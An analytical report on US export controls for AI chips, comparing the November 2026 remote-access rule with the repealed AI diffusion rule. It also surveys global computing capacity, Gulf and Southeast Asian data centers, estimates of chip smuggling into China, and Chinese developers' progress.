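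In these five countries, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence, as long as someone reports the shipments. Stan says that American companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says that the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The two can be the same company, for instance when Microsoft moves servers from Virginia to its own data center in Malaysia. The exemption does not cover the Gulf states, and the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to American companies.

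The three buyers from the earlier Malaysian example, who each wanted 60,000 H100s, would now face different conditions. The American cloud company would need no licence if it met the reporting requirements, but the French and Malaysian companies would both need one. The diffusion rule put the French company in a favoured group because France was an ally, but in Malaysia it now has no such advantage over a local company. BIS could approve the full 60,000 chips or more for either company, because neither faces a published quota.

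A third part of the rule concerns companies that design chips and pay others to make them. In a separate regulation in January 2025, BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-center chip unless they had certain evidence to the contrary. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country subject to the chip licence requirement. BIS wanted to oversee companies that might use factories in third countries to make chips they could not buy. A Singaporean chip designer may now find it harder to place an order with TSMC, even for a product unrelated to AI.

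BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and "downgrading the country's status" among the possible consequences. The Commerce Department, which had objected in May 2025 to downgrading dozens of friendly countries, now proposed downgrading individual countries in response to their conduct.

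### What BIS removed and what it kept

The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, classification 4E091 for model weights and several licence exceptions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives a longer list that includes the first-tier and small-order exceptions, the supplement listing the favoured countries, the country quotas, the caps on validated end users, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and red flag 28, which warned cloud companies about customers who might export a model.

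Without 4E091, no general US export control applies to the weights of frontier models, but the government has restricted particular models. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported on 1 July that the administration had lifted export restrictions on Anthropic models after improved safeguards addressed its concerns about national security and cyberattacks. Those restrictions covered one developer's models, whereas 4E091 would have applied to any closed model above a published threshold.

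BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule. One was the manufacturing exception for factories that handle chips without keeping them. It is more useful now that plants in Malaysia and Thailand are subject to a licence requirement.

The other was the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, which keeps them under US jurisdiction wherever they go. Jurisdiction alone does not mean a chip needs a licence, so a Polish company can again buy H100s freely for its own use. But it allows BIS to require a licence for the same chips if they will serve a Chinese company from Warsaw. Without this part of the diffusion rule, BIS would have struggled to apply section 744.24 to chips that never passed through the United States.

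### The two rules compared

| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restricts | Buyers of chips and closed weights worldwide, especially those headquartered outside the first tier | Data centers serving companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries; buyers in countries subject to a licence requirement |
| Where | Everywhere, with broad exceptions for first-tier companies | Everywhere for data centers with such customers; otherwise in the countries listed before 2025 and five new ones |
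| Main measure | TPP bought or installed, by buyer, country and company | More than 12 million TPP supplied to the restricted customers; location of the buyer |
| Rented chips | Permission needed in some cases to train models of 10^26 operations or more | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, for training or running models, except commercial recommender systems |
| Model weights | Licence for closed models of 10^26 operations or more | No control |
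| Share of computing power kept at home | At least 50 percent for American companies with universal status | No requirement |
| Does it limit developers outside China? | Yes. It was meant to keep second-tier developers about a year behind | Only indirectly. Some need a licence for chips, but there is no quota or limit on the size of their models |

The last two rows show the largest change in purpose. BIS wrote the diffusion rule to influence where anyone could train a frontier model, while its November 2026 rule was concerned with who would use the computing power. An American company can now build its largest training cluster in Malaysia, and an Indian company can build one in Mumbai, if they can get the chips and do not provide much computing power to Chinese customers. BIS could still refuse a Malaysian or Emirati developer a licence because of a cluster's size, but it has published no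 rule requiring it to.

The November 2026 rule is stricter on Chinese developers. The diffusion rule let Chinese companies train on rented chips using up to just under 10^26 operations. A Chinese company would now have trouble doing even a tenth of that at a single data center in one year without the provider needing a licence. The new rule also expressly covers running models, which the diffusion rule left almost entirely unrestricted.

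### Reactions

Congressional Republicans who wanted tougher controls on China welcomed the new rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said the rule showed the United States was serious about "closing dangerous export control loopholes", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He also said the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China. His statement was firmer than the policy, because BIS had agreed in January to consider applications to export certain advanced chips to China and would now consider applications from data centers that wanted to serve Chinese companies.

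Gayed, who was recommending Nvidia's shares at the time, praised the rule for the opposite reason. He called it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy and thought it favoured American cloud companies over foreign ones in five fast-growing markets. He was right about the advantage for American companies, since the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, but his claim about deregulation is true only of the text of the regulations. Nobody had enforced the caps, so removing them changed little in practice, while buyers in five countries and providers with Chinese customers faced new requirements. The rules that a Malaysian data-center company actually had to follow became stricter on 19 November 2026.

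Lawyers who advise the industry focused on the details. Morrison Foerster said some of the changes were generally expected, but others were not and would have major implications for many industries. It said companies should consider submitting comments on the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites in particular. A higher limit would let cloud companies keep more Chinese customers, and a narrower definition of linked sites would make it easier to separate those customers from the rest of their business.

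*New Export Controls on Remote Access*, by Kurland (2026) at CSIS, likewise treated the rule as a way to restrict China's access to computing power that would affect industry and US-China competition. Participants in this debate said little about where American companies should train their own frontier models, which had been a central concern of the diffusion rule.

The five newly listed countries have reason to object. BIS grouped them by their risk of diversion but exempted American companies operating there. The exemption makes sense if BIS trusts those companies more and can punish them more easily. But a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers needs a licence to build a data center in São Paulo that an American competitor could build without one.

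## Who has trained frontier models outside the United States since?

Outside the United States, only Chinese companies have come close to the frontier since May 2025, and they did so under much stricter export controls than the diffusion rule would have imposed on most other countries. No developer from a second-tier country appears to have trained a frontier model, although most could buy chips without limit. Developers in France, South Korea and Japan, whose chip purchases the rule would have left almost unrestricted, have not reached the frontier either.

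Because the caps never applied, there were no capped countries in this period to compare with uncapped ones. Where training happens also depends on money, electricity and skilled researchers, and a country without a frontier model may have lacked any of them. The period is also only eighteen months long, and a large data center can take nearly two years to build.

### Where the computing power is

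According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch traces the chips mainly through customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

The US share has been rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its average chip was little more than half as powerful as the world average.

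The pattern is different for data-center capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates the capacity of data centers of all kinds at the end of 2026.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Data-center capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW (50%) | 24 GW (22%) | 31 GW (28%) |

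China's share of data center capacity is more than twice its share of AI computing power. This suggests that China is short of chips rather than buildings or electricity, though the comparison is rough because many of these data centers run websites and ordinary business software.

Neither set of figures separates the 18 first-tier allies from the second-tier countries. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union's share of frontier AI computing power below 5 percent. It puts China's share at 15 percent, which shows how much the estimates vary.

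Individual sites are easier to assign to the rule's three groups:

| Site | Country and group | H100-equivalents | Who runs or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States, first tier | 1,475,000 (November 2026) | SpaceXAI |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia, second tier | 280,000 (January 2026) | DayOne, for its customers |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates, second tier | 250,000 (forecast for December 2026) | G42, for OpenAI |
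| Horinger | China, third tier | About 100,000 | Huawei |

The Horinger figure follows from an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that Huawei's site has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The two second-tier sites are therefore much larger than Huawei's. China may have larger sites that outsiders have not measured. Epoch covers 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its July 2026 list included only three in China, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

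American companies own an even larger share of the world's AI computing power than its location suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, and xAI about another 3 percent. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), or perhaps 8 or 9 percent with smuggled chips. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

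### The developers

| Group | Main developers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | At the frontier |
| Other first-tier countries | Mistral (France), several South Korean companies | Behind the best Chinese open-weight models |
| Second tier | Two state-backed institutes in Abu Dhabi | No sign of a frontier model |
| Third tier | Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance (all China) | The best are some months behind |

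The best measurement of how far Chinese models trail is Epoch AI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, though the gap may be different for other skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, came close to the leading American models on several tests and passed them on some, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing.

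*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the operations used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database and finds that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of the total. The database omits many models, but it probably would not miss a frontier model from India or Brazil.

### The Gulf

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia with hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the technology site Fudzilla. The American and Emirati governments also announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE. The main Saudi buyer, a new state-owned AI company called Humain, planned to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

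Licences did not come until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each chip has the computing power of roughly 2.5 H100s, so each company could buy up to about 88,000 H100-equivalents. The diffusion rule would have let an approved company install 100,000 in a second-tier country by then. The first licences for Gulf companies were therefore roughly in line with the caps, though the companies could ask for more without waiting for published quotas to rise.

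Announcements are a poor guide to what companies have built. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of announced large sites in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, but warns that these projects carry a higher risk of delay or failure than those in the United States or Europe. Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE is more useful because Epoch tracks construction, but the forecast does not count delivered chips. Epoch also warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow data-center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

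The commercial case for building in the UAE is strong. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* ranks the UAE and the United States as the top data-center locations, with the UAE placing so high largely because projects start operating sooner there. It estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the US price for electricity if it can open a year earlier. American officials worried about such incentives when they wrote the diffusion rule.

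But the main user of the largest Gulf site is OpenAI, so a frontier model trained there would still be an American one.

Abu Dhabi's own developers have been less ambitious. In 2023 the city's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using Amazon's cloud. By the usual formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. In 2025 the city's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, but they built it on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is much smaller than Falcon 180B.

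Neither project came near the limits the diffusion rule would have set. Gulf governments could have paid for a much larger run, and Falcon shows that they could rent the chips. They may have lacked a large enough team, or they may have decided that hosting OpenAI was a better use of their money. Their new data centers opened too recently to tell whether local developers will use them for larger runs.

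### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

In Southeast Asia, too, the developers using the largest clusters are often foreign, but many of them are Chinese. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The four countries had about 85 large data centers at the end of September 2026, and companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies that build, supply or run such sites.

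Growth has been fastest in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Caijing reports that contracted data-center capacity there rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. When CSIS criticized the diffusion rule, it said Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-center industry by 2026.

People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies "train abroad and run at home". Training needs the best chips in one place, so the companies rent a cluster in Malaysia or Thailand. Running the finished model needs less powerful chips, which they have in China. This was mostly legal before November 2026, but a Chinese company broke the law if it was on a US blacklist and had no licence, if it deceived the provider about who it was, or if it moved the chips to China.

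Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

Thailand may have hosted a training run much closer to the frontier. In July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had trained its model on a cluster of GB300s there. If Kratsios was right, a Chinese company has trained a near-frontier model in a second-tier country.

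The diffusion rule might not have prevented this. Its restrictions on rented chips applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but Moonshot published K3's weights. The rule would have worked indirectly, by limiting how many chips the Thai data center could buy and requiring its owner to report them.

The rental business kept growing until the November 2026 rule. Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, or some 20 times the current licensing threshold for such a data center. In early November, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they expected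 new restrictions, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### The Megaspeed affair

Chinese companies can also get chips by smuggling them. Much of the debate about smuggling concerns Megaspeed, which began as part of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

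The suspicion comes from Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed's data centers, which found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing 50,000 chips were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, since most appear to have been newer Blackwell chips. That is more than twice what the diffusion rule would have let all of Malaysia's ordinary licensed buyers combined install by the end of 2027.

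US authorities were slow to act. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that they began their inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after Jensen Huang had briefly lost his job over the scandal. Nvidia's board brought him back the same day.

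Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the listing but did not say that any had taken place. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. This is evidence that Blackwell chips reached China, but not that they were the ones missing from Malaysia.

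The diffusion rule would have made Megaspeed's business harder even without a cap. To buy on this scale, Megaspeed would have had to become a validated end user, disclose its owners and report the chips at each site twice a year. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, still found its ownership hard to trace. But companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, which would have been too late for any chips that had already gone missing.

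### How many chips did smugglers move?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods and has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch listed indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that the known cases were probably about a quarter of all smuggling, but could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

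The second method starts with the black market in China. Epoch multiplied the probable number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell (about 200 to 12,000 a year). It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own shipments, which gave a total of about 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
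| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Two of these estimates draw on the third, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the Center for a New American Security's figure for 2024, and Epoch used the center's method for its own count of the black market. If the center was wrong about the number of dealers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

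Epoch's other method also relies on very few cases, with Megaspeed and one American criminal case making up nearly nine tenths of its list. FDD (2026) reports that prosecutors in the criminal case accused three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro Computer of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The listed buyer did not have room to store or use so many servers.

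Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have held ordinary processors. But the gap is large, and the figures cover only one route.

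Malaysia has since tightened its own controls. It began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, and in October 2026 it announced that it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the gap in the trade figures.

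### How Chinese developers keep up

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 |
| Nvidia H20s bought legally before April 2025 | About 220,000 |
| Other legal imports and Chinese-made chips | About 1 million |

This is a small share of the world total, but 50,000 H100s could complete the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, in less than ten months. China has about 40 times as many. It therefore has enough chips for a frontier run despite the export controls, but the controls have left its developers with less computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and have made it harder to put very large numbers of the best chips in one place.

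Smuggled American-designed chips and Nvidia H20s provide at least 40 percent of China's computing power. The total American-designed share is higher, because Chinese companies also bought earlier Nvidia chips legally. Chinese chips are unlikely to replace American ones soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

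Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the figures for chips inside China understate the computing power they can use for training. Nusajaya alone has more computing power than all the H20s that China bought legally, although its Chinese customers may use only part of it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese companies rent abroad.

American officials also attribute much of China's progress to distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and called this covert theft. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from self-reliance and international cooperation, and objected to politicizing technology.

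Distillation probably helps most at the end of training. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion, less than 0.2 percent of the tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Such data can teach a model to reason through problems or use software tools, but a developer still has to do most of the training itself. No one can reliably say how many months of the gap distillation has closed, because Chinese developers' own efficiency improvements would look much the same from outside.

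Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Even without export controls, they could not have bought as many chips as their American competitors. Lower income therefore explains some of the remaining gap, which makes it hard to say how much the controls have slowed them.

### Allies that could buy freely

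If chip access were the main obstacle, the first-tier countries should have produced several frontier developers. They could buy as many chips as they wanted before the diffusion rule, could still have done so under it, and can now.

Countries other than the United States and China have produced few notable models of any kind. Using Epoch AI's data, MUFG counts 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from the United Kingdom.

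France's Mistral is the best-known European developer. It trained Mistral Large 3, its flagship model of December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. That is 6 percent of what the diffusion rule would have allowed ordinary buyers in one second-tier country, so Mistral could still have trained the model if the United States had put France in the second tier.

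South Korea has tried harder to catch up through spending. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply the government and several large companies with more than 260,000 chips, and the government is paying for a competition to build national models. Under the rule, most second-tier countries could not have bought that many chips without approved data-center operators. The chips will take years to arrive, so their effect on South Korea's models will be easier to judge in the late 2020s than in 2026. Japan had the same access to chips and a larger economy, but it has not produced a frontier developer either.

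Countries that are allowed to buy chips may still be unable to get them. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a limit on the growth of AI computing power in 2026. In a shortage, chips tend to go to the buyers with the most money and the earliest orders, mostly the American companies that already own 71 percent of them. Data centers also have to wait for power. The Carnegie Endowment considers how soon a site can get electricity more important than energy prices or tax incentives, so a government that offers subsidies but takes years to connect a data center to the grid may achieve little.

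A country that has not trained a frontier model does not necessarily lack skilled researchers. Google DeepMind is based in London and helps build Google's frontier Gemini models. Britain therefore has people who can train such models, but they work for an American company that can pay for the computing power.

### What the caps would probably have changed

The caps would probably have made little difference to developers in second-tier countries up to late 2026. A country allocation of 50,000 H100s was many times larger than the cluster Mistral used, and no developer in India, Brazil or the Gulf seems to have attempted a run that the caps would have prevented. We can be fairly confident about this because these developers did not reach the frontier even without caps. The main doubt is whether investors would have started other projects if they had expected unlimited chips for longer than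 the 18 months since the government dropped the rule.

The caps would have mattered more to owners of large data centers in Malaysia and the UAE. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) predicted that the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, because American cloud companies would buy the chips instead and install them elsewhere. Demand since then makes this likely. DayOne would probably have had fewer chips in Johor, and companies such as Microsoft would have had more in the United States and allied countries.

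The diffusion rule would have left Chinese developers with fewer chips to rent from independent data centers in Malaysia. An American cloud company could still have served them, as long as they trained smaller models or perhaps planned to publish the weights. The reporting requirements might have limited Chinese access to chips more than the caps, since smugglers relied on buyers who did not have to show where their chips were. Estimates of smuggling differ by a factor of five or more, so it is impossible to say how many months this would have added to China's lag behind the United States.

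American companies have so far kept most of their growth in the United States, though no rule required it. The US share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The caps would have mattered to them later, above all at Stargate UAE, where G42's plans for 2028 far exceed the quota it could have received. Unless BIS had raised the quota, OpenAI would have had to find most of that capacity elsewhere.
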